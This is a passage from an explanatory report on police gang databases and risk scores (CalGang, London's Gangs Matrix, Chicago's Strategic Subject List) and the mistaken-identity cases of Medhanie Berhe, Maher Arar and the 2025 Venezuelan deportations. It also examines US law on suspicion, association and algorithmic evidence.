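Police officials told the auditors that an entry had little effect on anyone because CalGang only pointed to other documents. CalGang's rules barred officers from using it as the basis for expert testimony or for screening job applicants. But the auditors found at least four appeal cases that referred to CalGang as support for an opinion about whether someone was a gang member, and three agencies admitted using it for employment or military screening. The auditors said these uses did not appear to be common.

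The state's Department of Justice and three of the four agencies agreed with the recommendations, but Sonoma rejected the findings. Its administrator defended treating resisting arrest as a gang offence and argued that "possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime". The auditors pointed out that this reasoning assumes the person is a gang member, which the arrest was supposed to help establish.

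### CalGang after the reforms

A 2017 law put California's Department of Justice in charge of the CalGang database, and detailed regulations followed in 2020. Police must now notify people they add, and those people can contest the entry in writing, according to California Policy Lab's *Trends in California's Application of Gang Enhancements* (2026). Entries expire after five years for adults and three for people added as juveniles. The regulations exclude children under 13. They also prohibit agencies from disclosing CalGang records for decisions about jobs, education or housing, or for immigration enforcement, unless a statute or regulation requires it.

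The California Department of Justice counted 9,948 records in the state's gang database on September 30, 2025, over 93 percent fewer than in 2015. Very little of the recent decline came from officials finding mistakes. The database shrank by 3,743 records in the year to September 2025, and all but 75 of that decline is the difference between the 5,650 records that expired and the 1,982 that police added. Officers were also adding fewer people before the audit, with about 30,000 added in 2010 but fewer than 15,000 in the first eleven months of 2015.

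Audits by the California Department of Justice now give much better results for individual entries. The department reported that 15 of the 750 records it checked in the year to September 2024 failed, or about 2 percent. That figure is only roughly comparable with the 13 percent in 2016 because the samples and rules were different.

The results for the gangs themselves were worse. The department completed reviews of 615 gangs that year, and 154 (25 percent) failed, nearly all because they did not meet the definition of a gang. Another 117 failed the following year. When a gang fails, the police have to delete its members' entries too. An officer can therefore be right about whom a person spends time with and what they call themselves, but wrong to put them in the database. Some of these groups may be real gangs whose files lack the necessary evidence. In 2016 Sonoma and Santa Ana could not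 show that the gangs they added had met the definition when they were added, although the auditors found that the groups met it by the time of the audit.

People rarely challenge their entries. Agencies received 25 requests for removal in the year to September 2024 and granted four, and the courts decided no petitions. The low number of requests could mean that most entries are right, but people may also not understand the notice or may expect to lose. In 2016 the auditors found that Los Angeles and Santa Ana had failed to give proper notice in more than 70 percent of 129 juvenile cases. The notices they did send gave families too little information to contest the label.

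Despite the restrictions on sharing, federal and out-of-state agencies without access to CalGang can ask a California agency to search it for them if they show that they need the information and have a right to it. The ban on using CalGang for immigration enforcement therefore depends partly on how well a local officer checks the reason for the request.

### Victims and offenders in London

The Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots to identify people at risk of committing gang crime or becoming victims of it, according to the BBC's *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. It held alleged gang members' names, birth dates and addresses, along with intelligence about guns and knives. Each person also had a traffic-light risk rating based on arrests, convictions and other intelligence, including social media use, according to Privacy International's *UK Information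 Commissioner issues enforcement notice against Metropolitan Police Gangs Violence Matrix*.

It is sensible to put likely offenders and likely victims on the same list, because they are often the same people. A man whose friend has just been shot may be planning revenge, and he may also be the next target. But if he is only a target, he needs protection, and a list that does not separate likely victims from likely offenders can lead the police to treat him as a suspect.

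The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, began investigating the Gangs Matrix in October 2017 after Amnesty International raised concerns. In November 2018 it issued an enforcement notice, a legal order to make changes. IAPP's *ICO finds MPS use of Gangs Matrix violates data protection laws* reports that the ICO found the police had failed to distinguish victims from perpetrators and had shared too much data with third parties. Amnesty had complained that the third parties included housing associations and job centres. A landlord who receives a tenant's name from a gang list has no easy way to find out that the police added it because somebody attacked the tenant.

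OnLondon's *Met Police slammed for multiple and serious failures* reports that the ICO also described the use of the Matrix as "unclear and inconsistently applied" and said it had lacked effective central control for several years. Privacy International adds that the police lacked basic protections such as encryption and data-sharing agreements. These breaches of data-handling rules make wrong labels more likely, but they do not show how many people on the Matrix were wrongly labelled.

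The ICO concluded that "there was a valid purpose for the database", according to Local Government Lawyer, and gave the police six months to comply with the law. The police said the Matrix had "saved lives". That could be true even if every finding in the notice is right, because a data protection investigation does not measure whether a list prevents violence.

The London mayor's office had conducted its own review and made nine recommendations, which the police had until the end of 2019 to complete. MOPAC (2021), the mayor's office for policing and crime, later described what the police had done about each. The BBC reported that the police removed 374 names. These people were not necessarily listed in error, since a person can leave a gang or stop being a risk.

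In November 2022 the police settled a legal challenge that the civil liberties group Liberty brought on behalf of the musician Awate Suleiman and the campaign group UNJUST UK. The police accepted that they had operated the Matrix unlawfully, in breach of the right to private life, and agreed to remove more than 1,000 people they rated low risk. In early 2024 they replaced it with the Violence Harm Assessment, which is meant to identify people by their involvement in violence, whether or not they belong to a gang. The police therefore no longer have to decide who is a gang member, but they still have to distinguish offenders from victims.

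### Chicago's list of likely victims

Chicago's Strategic Subject List was, at least at first, closer to network analysis than either gang database. Upturn's *What is the system trying to predict?* traces the idea to research by Andrew Papachristos, the sociologist who found that gunshot victims in Boston clustered in a small network. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the software for the Chicago police, and Papachristos did not help create the list.

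The first version used co-arrests, in which police arrest two or more people together, to predict who would be murdered. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated a pilot that began in March 2013. If the police had arrested Ann with Bob, and somebody later killed Bob, Ann had a first-degree link to a murder victim. If they had arrested Ann with Carl, and Carl with Bob, she had a second-degree link. The software counted both kinds of link over five years and gave recent ones more weight. Ann's predicted risk rose faster with each additional link.

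The evaluation's figures support the idea that violence clusters in networks. Of about 873,000 people with arrest records, 17,754 (2 percent) had at least one such link, and they accounted for about 16 percent of the city's 405 murder victims over the following year. Their risk of being murdered was roughly one in 270, about 12 times that of other people with arrest records. The true difference may be smaller, because some people in the records had probably died or moved away.

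This is a good reason to offer help to people with several links, but a poor reason to treat them as criminals, since the model was predicting who would be killed. It also missed most of the victims, because about 84 percent of them had no recorded link to an earlier murder victim. More than 99 percent of the people with links were not murdered that year.

The police put 426 people on the pilot list. They planned to include the 20 people with the highest scores in each district and anyone who scored above a certain level, but headquarters staff also used their own judgement and left out some people with high scores. This allowed Saunders and colleagues to compare people on the list with similar people who were not, giving more weight to unlisted people whose scores, arrests and other characteristics were closest to those of people on the list.

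Being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or murdered. Murders across the city fell by about four a month when the list was introduced, but the decline had started earlier. People on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, though. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases.

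If that explanation is right, the police turned a list of likely victims into a list of suspects. Another possible explanation is that headquarters staff, who used intelligence to decide whom to include, picked people who were already more involved in shootings than their arrest records showed. The statistical comparison could not adjust for information the researchers did not have.

The pilot was also a weak test of whether such a list can save lives. Saunders and colleagues say a very high-risk person might have a 1 percent chance of being murdered in a year. At that rate, about four of the 426 would have died, too few to reveal a modest improvement. Most of them also received little help. Commanders had no clear instructions, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of the management presentations the researchers observed. The usual response was to tell officers to contact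 the people on it. Only one of the 22 districts formally offered services, through visits by a commander and a representative of a non-profit group.

### A score for everyone arrested

The list later became a much larger scoring system. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) examined its last two versions, using police data, arrest reports and interviews. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score predicting whether they would be involved in a shooting as a victim or an offender.

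The police had dropped co-arrests from the formula by the fifth version, so the faults the inspector found in that version are weak evidence about the original network method. The fifth version used a person's age at their latest arrest, their arrests for certain offences, the number of times they had been shot or assaulted, and their gang affiliation. A mistake in the police's gang records could therefore change a person's score. The sixth version left gang affiliation out.

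The system scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, even those arrested for minor, non-violent offences. Although it was supposed to find likely victims, it did not score people who had been shot but never arrested, because the police had no identification numbers for them.

The formula also treated people who had been arrested as if they had committed the offence. An acquitted person kept the same score as a convicted person with the same arrest record. The inspector warned that this could punish people for crimes they had not been convicted of. If the police selected someone by score for a "custom notification", a warning that came with an offer of social services, that person could face harsher charges after a later arrest.

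The police also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man could stay out of trouble for more than two years without any change in his score. The inspector found other errors, including crimes dated after the supposed offender's death, but these affected only a small percentage of people.

Some officers greatly overestimated how many people with a score were gang members. About 16 percent of the people with a score in the fifth version were confirmed gang members in police records. One district commander thought the figure was about 95 percent, and an intelligence officer said that everyone with a score was a gang member. These officers made a role error when reading the scores, and improving the formula would not have prevented it.

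The scores nevertheless reached many people. Any sworn officer could look them up, and from March 2015 some appeared in arrest reports. District commanders could consider them when choosing repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. Outside the police, the sheriff's office had access to the scores, prosecutors sometimes received them, and emails to the mayor's office could mention whether someone involved in a shooting had one. Senior police staff, however, told the inspector that no outside agency had access.

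The police shut the system down on November 1, 2019, after telling the inspector in August that they planned to do so. They said they might develop similar programmes later. They had spent $3.8 million in federal grants on the system. Nobody had evaluated its second to fifth versions, and the police were already using the fifth when the evaluation of the first came out.

Computed scores are more consistent than a list built by officers. The Chicago formula gave people with the same data the same score, whereas in California the number of people listed without adequate support ranged from one in the Santa Clara sample to seven in Sonoma's. An officer can also record that someone admitted to being a gang member when they denied it, which a formula cannot do. But a bad rule in a formula affects everyone it scores, so counting arrests as guilt could affect hundreds of thousands of people at once.

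### Racial disparities

Black and Hispanic people made up 85 percent of the people in California's CalGang database in 2015 and 92 percent in 2025, by which time the database was much smaller. Black people accounted for about 21 percent of the records in both years, although they are only around 6 percent of the state's population. In London, Lander (2018) reported in *Gangs Matrix* that young Black men were overrepresented on the Matrix.

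In the Chicago pilot, 77 percent of the people on the list were Black, almost the same share as among everyone with a link to a murder victim. Choosing 426 people from this larger group therefore did not noticeably increase the racial disparity, which was already present in the co-arrest and murder records. The inspector general found that the racial breakdown of people with scores in the later system matched that of people arrested in the city. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, objected that the system disproportionately captured people of colour. Both can be true, because a system that reproduces the pattern of arrests also reproduces any bias in who gets arrested.

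These percentages alone cannot show how much of the disparity comes from wrong labels, because gang membership, the risk of being shot and the amount of police attention may also differ between groups. But some of the criteria make it easier to label people in certain places. The California auditors cited research suggesting that young people in neighbourhoods with many gangs may find it hard to avoid meeting the criteria, since their neighbours and relatives may be gang members and their own street may count as a gang area. Comparing the share of unsupported entries in each racial group would be a better test, but it would still miss bias that officers had written into the source documents, such as describing the same clothes as gang dress on a Black teenager but not on a white one.

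## Cases of people wrongly named

Auditors can count the unsupported entries in a database, but they rarely track what happens to the people listed. Individual cases can show what officials knew at each step and who could have stopped a mistake. Researchers cannot use these cases to estimate how often such mistakes happen, because journalists and judges look closely at cases that went badly wrong, and nobody compiles a comparable list of people whom officials labelled correctly. Many wrong labels also stay hidden, because people under secret police surveillance may never find out about it.

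Officials called only one of the people discussed here a leader, and there is no sign that a centrality score produced any of the labels. But officials used a person's contacts, or were instructed to use them, as part of the evidence for who he was or which group he belonged to.

### The wrong Medhanie

In October 2013, a trawler carrying more than 500 migrants from Libya capsized near the Italian island of Lampedusa, killing hundreds, according to a New Yorker article reposted on Seenthis. The disaster made Medhanie Yehdego Mered, an Eritrean known as "the General", one of Europe's most wanted smugglers.

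Italian investigators had wiretaps and Facebook pages. Open Migration describes a recorded call from June 2014 in which Mered boasted of smuggling more than 1,400 people to Italy in the previous week. That July, a woman named Semhar Yeman posted a picture of her baby on a motorbike, and four days later the same picture appeared on a profile said to be Mered's. Prosecutors believed she had a child with him.

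This kind of evidence can be quite good for identifying the people around a smuggler, but it is much weaker for deciding whether a particular man is the smuggler, because a friend, a cousin or a stranger on Facebook may have links to the same people. Medhanie Tesfamariam Berhe, an Eritrean refugee in Khartoum, Sudan, had the same first name as Mered. *How a Facebook friend request landed this Eritrean man in jail* (Taylor, 2020) reports that he later traced his troubles to a friend request he sent to a woman in the autumn of 2015.

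In mid-2016 police seized Berhe in a Khartoum coffee shop, and Sudan extradited him to Italy as Mered. Type Investigations (2017) quotes a British official who took credit for "tracking him down to Sudan".

Within days, friends and relatives said the prisoner was a poor former carpenter with no criminal background who hoped to join his siblings in the United States, according to The Maritime Executive's *Mistaken Identity in Migrant Trafficker Arrest?*. In Boise State Public Radio's *Eritrean Suspect Extradited To Italy Denies Being Top Migrant Smuggler* (2016), an interview broadcast on June 11, the Eritrean journalist Meron Estefanos identified him by his full name. By then, the Italian authorities were trying to establish which man they had.

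Prosecutors had some reason not to release the prisoner at once, since a real smuggler would also deny being one and his family might lie for him. The later evidence was stronger. The Irish Times' *Eritrean farmer released from Italian prison in mistaken identity case* reports that Mered, his wife and his brother all said Italy was holding the wrong man. Citi Newsroom reports that victims of the smuggling did not recognise the prisoner either, though Britain's National Crime Agency said it was confident in its intelligence-gathering process.

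The prosecutors blocked the DNA test that Berhe's side offered. According to VOA, Italian courts can admit evidence that emerges outside the investigation only if both sides agree. "We are basing our legal proceedings on other data, not on DNA," one prosecutor told the court.

In July 2019, after a 21-month trial, the court in Palermo ruled that Berhe was the victim of mistaken identity. It still convicted him of abetting people smuggling, sentenced him to five years in prison and fined him 100,000 euros, according to Arab News. The judges said he could go free because he had already spent three years in prison, but the police took him to a detention centre for migrants awaiting expulsion. *Eritrean wins asylum in Italy after mistaken trafficking charges*, in Business Standard, reports that he left the centre only in August, when Italy granted him asylum. Even if the conviction was right,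 it was for a much lesser role than running a smuggling operation. His lawyer said he would appeal.

The judges later gave their reasons in a 400-page document. According to News Sniffer's *Italian judges find 'serious neglect' in mistaken identity case*, they accused the investigators of "serious neglect" and called the accusations "patently inconsistent and inadequate".

Investigators mistook Berhe for Mered. They may have been entirely right that Mered ran a large smuggling network, and a better measure of leadership would not have helped Berhe, because the error was about who he was. Software's clearest role was in correcting the mistake. In *The Paradox of Humanitarian Recognition*, Berhane credits voice recognition software and a genetic test with finally clearing Berhe.

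### Maher Arar and a walk in the rain

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) set up a unit in Ottawa to investigate Abdullah Almalki, whom it suspected of links to al-Qaeda. On October 12 officers watched him meet Maher Arar, a citizen of both Canada and Syria, at a café. The two men walked in the rain and talked for 20 minutes. The officers then found that Arar had named Almalki as his emergency contact on a rental application.

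Justice Dennis O'Connor, who led a public inquiry into what followed, thought the police had done good work up to that point. In his 2006 report, available from Public Safety Canada, he concluded that the officers had reasonable grounds to watch the meeting and to treat Arar as a "person of interest", meaning someone who might have useful information. They never considered him a suspect. O'Connor noted that Almalki had never been charged, so the suspicion about Arar rested on an unproven suspicion about Almalki.

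Later that month the unit asked Canadian and American customs to look out for Arar and his wife, Monia Mazigh. The request described them as "Islamic Extremist individuals suspected of being linked to the Al Qaeda terrorist movement". The police had no evidence that this was true of either of them. They had no information connecting Mazigh to Almalki, who was a suspect, so she received the label because her husband had met him.

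The unit also gave American agencies other documents that described Arar as a suspect, a target and a "principal subject" of the investigation. One was a diagram titled "Bin Laden's Associates: Al Qaeda Organization in Ottawa", which linked him directly to Almalki. Some of the supporting details were also wrong.

| What the inquiry established | What Canadian police told American agencies |
|---|---|
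| Almalki's brother was not sure whether Arar and Almalki did business together | The brother said that they did |
| Arar lived in Ottawa when he met Almalki there | Arar travelled from Quebec for the meeting |
| Arar agreed to an interview on conditions that his lawyer recommended | Arar refused to be interviewed |
| Arar left for Tunisia five months after the request for an interview | Arar left suddenly, soon after the request |
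| Arar was not near Washington on September 11, 2001 | Arar was in the Washington area that day |

Each mistake in the table makes Arar look more suspicious. O'Connor did not think anyone had lied. The officers were experienced criminal investigators, but few had worked on national security, and they wrongly believed that their superiors had suspended the usual rules for sharing information. Those rules required them to check that information was relevant and reliable, and to attach a written limit on its use. In April 2002 the unit gave the Americans its entire database on three compact discs, without a written limit.

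The Canadian government later pointed out that only 94 of the more than 25,000 documents the unit supplied mentioned Arar, and argued that the Americans could see he was a minor figure. O'Connor replied that the police had described Arar as Almalki's "close associate", so any document that cast suspicion on Almalki could also cast suspicion on Arar, even if it did not mention him. Similarly, in a network chart, new evidence against one person can make everyone connected to that person look more suspicious.

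American officials detained Arar on September 26, 2002, as he changed planes in New York on his way home to Canada. On October 4 the RCMP unit told them that it had not completed a link analysis and could not indicate any links between Arar and al-Qaeda. This was accurate, but the unit did not withdraw the earlier labels. When an FBI official asked again on October 7, an officer answered that the unit had no link except the one through Almalki.

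Within hours, the US immigration service issued an order declaring Arar a member of al-Qaeda. Before dawn the next day, officials took him from his cell and put him on a plane. He was soon in Syria, where interrogators tortured him and the authorities imprisoned him for almost a year.

The public part of the removal order relied on Arar's own statements that he had done business with Almalki three times, had talked with him in the rain and knew another suspect. Canadian police had already given the FBI much of this information, so his answers may have seemed to confirm the case against him while adding little to it. O'Connor thought the answers fell "well short" of showing membership. Part of the order remains classified, and the United States declined to take part in the inquiry, so American officials may have had other evidence. O'Connor doubted it, because they had never shared any with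 Canada and were still asking the RCMP for evidence on the day of the order. He concluded that they had very likely relied on Canadian information, but found no evidence that Canadian officials had agreed to the removal.

The label also led to what looked like new evidence against Arar. In November 2002 Canada's foreign ministry received a summary of a statement he had made in Syrian custody, probably under torture. The ministry passed the summary to the police and the intelligence service without warning them about the likely torture, and this made some officials more suspicious of him.

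Arar's case combined a link error with a role error. The walk in the rain happened, but the police had no basis for treating it as a sign of extremism, and the American order classed an acquaintance as a member. Neither error required an algorithm. Computers mattered mainly because they made it easy to copy a whole investigation, and because more than 30,000 American officials had access to the customs system that the police sent their request about Arar and Mazigh to. The system may not have held the request's exact wording.

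O'Connor thought routine checking would have prevented most or all of the inaccuracies. He strongly supported sharing intelligence with the United States but objected to how the police had described a person they knew little about. "Labels have a way of sticking to individuals," he wrote. His report came out about four years after Arar's removal. Canada compensated Arar, but the United States refused repeated Canadian requests to take him off its terrorist watch list, according to Whitaker (2008), a study for the Canadian research institute IRPP.

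### Eight points for membership

On March 15, 2025, the US government flew Venezuelans it accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua to a maximum-security prison in El Salvador. President Trump had just invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, against the gang's members. CBS News later published the names of 238 men, according to a timeline in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Proclamation 10903*.

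The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) contains the paper form that officers were to use to decide who was a member. An officer adds up points for different kinds of evidence, and a total of 8 or more normally "validates" the person as a member. With 6 or 7 points, the officer may validate the person after consulting a supervisor and government lawyers. A person with 5 or fewer should not be validated "at this time", although according to the form, a low score is not a finding that someone is not a member.

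Some items are strong evidence, such as a conviction for activity related to the gang or an admission of membership to an officer, each worth 10 points. But an officer can reach 8 points in several ways without any conviction, admission or evidence of a crime.

| Evidence | Points | Must the officer consult government lawyers? |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data containing members' information, and a group photo with two known members | 6 + 2 | No |
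| Phone data containing members' information, and a home shared with known members | 6 + 2 | No |
| A police or intelligence report naming the person as a member, and a gang tattoo | 4 + 4 | No |
| A gang tattoo, a group photo with two known members, and a home shared with known members | 4 + 2 + 2 | Yes |
| A gang tattoo, and clothing known to indicate allegiance to the gang | 4 + 4 | Yes |

The last two combinations require a consultation because all their points come from the form's categories for symbols and association. Phone data is in a different category, "Documents and Communications", so it does not trigger this requirement, even though having someone's details in a phone is also a form of association. In every case, a supervisor must review the officer's decision and sign the form. The supervisor may ask for an interview with the person but does not have to.

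Adding up the points treats each item as separate evidence, when several may have the same cause. Suppose a man rents a room in a flat where two gang members also live. He shares their home (2 points), probably has their numbers in his phone (6), and may appear with them in a photo (2). An officer could give him 10 points, as many as for a gang-related conviction, largely because of where he lives. The form also has no rule against counting the same photo twice, so if he posts it online, it may earn 2 points as a social media post showing activity with members and 2 more as a group photo.

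The form does not define a "known member" either. If officers count people they have already validated, one wrong label can help produce another, much as an entry in the CalGang database could support listing a person's friends. The 4 points for a police or intelligence report carry the same risk, since the report may be based on a tattoo or a friendship. The guidance gives no error rate for the form and no explanation of how officials chose the points.

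The tattoo evidence is also disputed. The Miami Herald's *U.S. uses point system to identify, deport Venezuelans* reports that the Department of Homeland Security has linked Tren de Aragua to Chicago Bulls jerseys and to images of trains, stars, clocks and the basketball player Michael Jordan's "Jumpman" logo. Experts who have studied Venezuelan gangs for more than a decade told the newspaper that the gang does not identify its members by tattoos. The Venezuelan sociologist Roberto Briceño León thought the form's symbols came from gangs elsewhere in Latin America. If these experts are right, a tattoo of a train should count for few points or none.

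### What is known about the men

The government says all the men it sent to El Salvador had ties to the gang. Families and lawyers say many had no criminal record. Records support the family in at least one case. The Miami Herald reports that Frengel Reyes Mota, a 24-year-old asylum seeker, had no criminal record in either Venezuela or the United States. Another man had received refugee status after a 17-month background check by the US government. Several families said officials had relied only on tattoos, though one of the deported men had no tattoos.

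Someone with a clean record may still be a gang member, because he may never have been caught or may have arrived too recently to have acquired an American record. The government can therefore fairly object to treating every man without a conviction as a mistake. But a conviction for theft would not show membership of Tren de Aragua either. Each case depends on the evidence connecting the man to this particular gang, and the blank form lists what officers could count as evidence without recording what they counted in any case.

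In most of the cases, this makes it impossible to tell whether officials made an identity error, a link error, a role error or no error. Neiyerver Adrián Leon Rengel, who spent four months in the Salvadoran prison, alleges in a lawsuit filed in March 2026 that officials wrongly identified him as a member. He is seeking at least 1.3 million dollars. A court that hears his claim could examine the evidence about him individually.

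### Harm before a trial

Some researchers worry less about wrong accusations than about missing evidence, because they expect the justice system to remove the mistakes. Berlusconi and colleagues point out that investigators, prosecutors and courts routinely discard irrelevant information. In Operation Oversize, the Italian mafia case, about half of the people in the wiretap records no longer appeared by the time of the judgment. For example, the police discarded the links of a person who had phoned several dealers to buy small amounts of drugs but had played no part in the trafficking.

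The filter worked best on weak contacts. The links that disappeared before the arrest warrant averaged 1.6 calls, compared with about 4 for all links in the wiretap records, and none of the links with the most calls disappeared. Someone who rang a dealer once was therefore likely to drop out, but a defence lawyer or a brother who called every day might remain unless someone listened to the calls. The figures do not show how many of the people who dropped out were innocent, since some had taken part in minor crimes.

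Arar's case is better evidence that legal standards can stop a weak accusation. In January 2002 the police searched the homes of seven people but not Arar's, because they did not have enough information for a warrant. While he was in custody in New York, an FBI agent said the United States lacked the evidence to charge him, and an RCMP officer replied that Canada did too. The criminal standards would have protected him at both points. But the immigration service could act without meeting them, and it sent him abroad less than two weeks after his arrest.

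Berhe got a trial, and the court ruled correctly on his identity, but only after he had spent about three years in prison. The prosecutors whose mistake was in question had the power to keep out the DNA test. Ahmad Zaidan, the journalist whose phone the NSA's courier software ranked so highly, had a number in a terrorism database, with no known court decision to support it.

The March 2025 guidance instructed officers to tell each person they validated that he had no right to a hearing, an appeal or review by a court. Only other government employees had to check the officer's scoring, and the man might not have a chance to explain that a tattoo honoured his favourite basketball player or that a "known member" was his landlord. On April 11, after the Supreme Court had ruled that detainees must have notice and a chance to challenge their removal, the Department of Justice amended the guidance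 to allow them a reasonable time to file a petition of habeas corpus, which asks a court to decide whether a detention is lawful.

The change came four weeks after the flights. In July 2025, about 250 Venezuelans left the Salvadoran prison for Venezuela in exchange for ten US nationals, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The exchange did not establish whether any of them had belonged to the gang.

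## American law on suspicion, association and the right to answer

The US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether police may treat somebody as a criminal leader because of a network score. Judges apply older rules, usually only after officials have acted on the label. Which rule applies depends on whether officials stopped or arrested the person, punished them for belonging to a group, put them on a list or deported them, or used the evidence in court.

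### Suspicion from a link or a score

In 1976, police entered the Aurora Tap Tavern in Illinois with a warrant to search the bar and its bartender for heroin. They also patted down the customers and found heroin on one of them, Ventura Ybarra. The officers knew nothing about Ybarra except that he was in a bar whose bartender they suspected. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the search was unconstitutional. The police needed a reason to search Ybarra himself, because "mere propinquity to others independently suspected of criminal activity" does not create probable cause.

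Ybarra won even though he had heroin. A search must be justified by what the police knew beforehand, so an agency cannot defend a search based on a weak link by pointing to what it found. The U.S. Supreme Court also rejected Illinois's argument that police should be able to search anyone on small premises whom they reasonably believed to be "connected with" drug trafficking.

The best precedent for the police is *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003). Officers stopped a car with three men in it and found $763 in the glove compartment and five bags of cocaine behind the back armrest. None of the men would say who owned the drugs or the money, so the officers arrested all three. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the arrest of the front-seat passenger, reasoning that people sharing a small private car are more likely to be in business together than customers in a public bar.

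A link can therefore help establish probable cause if its circumstances suggest a shared crime. But an officer who sees only the link in a police database cannot tell whether the facts behind it resemble those in *Pringle* or those in *Ybarra*.

A brief stop requires only reasonable suspicion, and courts have been quite willing to accept database records as grounds for it. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy ran a truck's number plate, learned that its owner had a revoked licence, and stopped the truck on the assumption that the owner was driving. Eight justices approved the stop. The deputy's inference took one step, and he could have dropped it if he had seen that the driver was clearly someone else. Inferring a crime from a betweenness score takes several steps, and an officer cannot check any of them by looking at the driver.

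Officers may rely on another department's bulletin to stop someone, but under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the department that issued it must have had reasonable suspicion. By the same reasoning, a "potential member" tag alone should not justify a stop unless the facts behind it amount to reasonable suspicion. The tag should not be enough if the only fact is that a man was once a passenger in a gang member's car.

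### The argument over algorithmic suspicion

Courts developed the reasonable suspicion test for stops of strangers, when an officer usually knew only what he could see them doing. Ferguson (2015), in *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion*, argued that networked databases would turn the test from a protection against unreasonable stops into a way to justify them. A man standing on a corner is doing nothing suspicious, but an officer may suspect him if a database shows that two of the man's cousins have drug convictions.

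Michael Rich, another law professor, objected that courts judge suspicion on all the circumstances, and that software alone cannot do this. Joh (2015), in *What Big Data Means for the Fourth Amendment*, reviewed both articles and noted that police did not yet routinely use programs that alert them to suspicious people, though Ferguson and Rich expected that they soon would.

Brennan-Marquez (2017), in *Plausible Cause*, imagines a "Contraband Detector" that identifies homes likely to contain illegal weapons and is right 80 percent of the time. It displays only an address, and the police cannot tell which of its more than 100 inputs produced the result. If probable cause is simply a probability, a judge should sign a warrant to search the home. Brennan-Marquez thinks the judge should refuse, because the police must be able to explain why the facts they observed point to a crime. The judge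 can then compare that explanation with the best innocent one.

Calderoni's model of the Infinito investigation has already reached this level of accuracy, at least on paper. If precision were enough to justify a search, a judge could approve searches of everyone the model flagged as a leader, including the five people who were not leaders.

The opposing argument is that judges already rely on detectors that provide no reasons. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a drug dog's record in controlled tests can be enough to justify a search when the dog alerts. A tool with a measured success rate may give a judge more evidence than an officer's account of a hunch. Brennan-Marquez cites several scholars who want courts to consider such rates. Two of them, Bernard Harcourt and Tracey Meares, would abandon individual suspicion and use the randomised checkpoint as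 the model for a reasonable search.

In *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, Selbst (2017) sees merit in the claim that probable cause is about explanation, but argues that the imaginary detector hides flaws in the case against machines and that policy should start from how real machines work.

Requiring an explanation seems the better rule for leader labels. A dog alerts to the smell of drugs, which are illegal to possess, but a centrality score measures a pattern of contacts, which is not a crime. If the police had to explain why D in the seven-person network looked like a boss, they would say that D connects two crews, and a judge could ask whether D might be the crews' lawyer. But the experiments with Dutch officers suggest that people also trust advice that fits what they already believe, so a judge needs the error rate as well as a plausible explanation.

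### Osorio v. Kilmer

In 2024, police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after a face-recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, when he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Osorio then sued Ryan Kilmer, a Florence police detective, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. According to his complaint, the department's policy allowed officers to use matches only as leads.

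In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that a person has committed a crime. He also found "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and argued that he had violated no clearly established law, but the judge held that he was not immune from the suit at this stage.

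This is an early ruling by a single trial judge. It does not bind other courts, and Osorio still has to prove his case. But its reasoning applies at least as strongly to network scores, which do not connect anyone to a particular crime. A face match, by contrast, is a claim about who is in a picture, and the picture may show that person committing the crime.

A trial judge in Cleveland had already taken a similar view. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that he compared a facial recognition match to information from an anonymous informant, which cannot create probable cause on its own. The comparison also fits network scores well. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip must be reliable about the crime, not just about who the person is. The tipster had correctly described a boy at a bus stop,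 and the boy did have a gun, but the police had no sound reason to believe he had one before they searched him.

The protection in *Osorio* depends heavily on the word "uncorroborated". A court might accept further contacts with the same people as corroboration of a centrality score, even though those contacts only repeat the kind of evidence that produced it. A person also cannot rebut such a score by showing that he was somewhere else, as Osorio could rebut the match. The ruling concerns an arrest, so it does not settle whether a score could help to justify a brief stop.

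### When association can count against someone

The First Amendment limits what the government may infer from a person's associations. Junius Scales led the Communist Party in North and South Carolina and received a six-year sentence under a law against belonging to a group that advocates the violent overthrow of the government. In *Scales v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, but only by reading the law narrowly to require proof that he was an active member who knew the group's illegal aims and intended to bring them about.

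*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) comes closer to the problem of labelling someone a leader. Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, had boycotted white merchants, and some people had used violence to enforce it. The state courts held the organisers and many participants liable for more than a million dollars in lost business. Charles Evers, who led the boycott, had warned in a speech that people who broke it would have their necks broken.

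The Supreme Court reversed the judgment without a dissent. A member of a group with both lawful and unlawful aims is liable only if they intended to further the unlawful ones. Evers's position and speeches were not enough to make him liable. The merchants could have won by proving, for example, that he had authorised, directed or ratified particular unlawful acts. Network analysis, however accurate, could not have supplied this proof, because it would only have identified Evers as the leader, which nobody disputed.

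Federal sentencing rules show how American law usually defines a criminal leader. A judge can increase the recommended sentence of someone who led or organised a crime involving five or more participants. Under the guidelines, judges should consider who made the decisions, recruited accomplices, planned the crime, claimed a larger share of the proceeds and controlled other people. The number of people someone knows is not one of the listed factors. Contacts may help to prove some of them, particularly recruitment, but a judge who relied on centrality alone would not be assessing whether the person led the crime.

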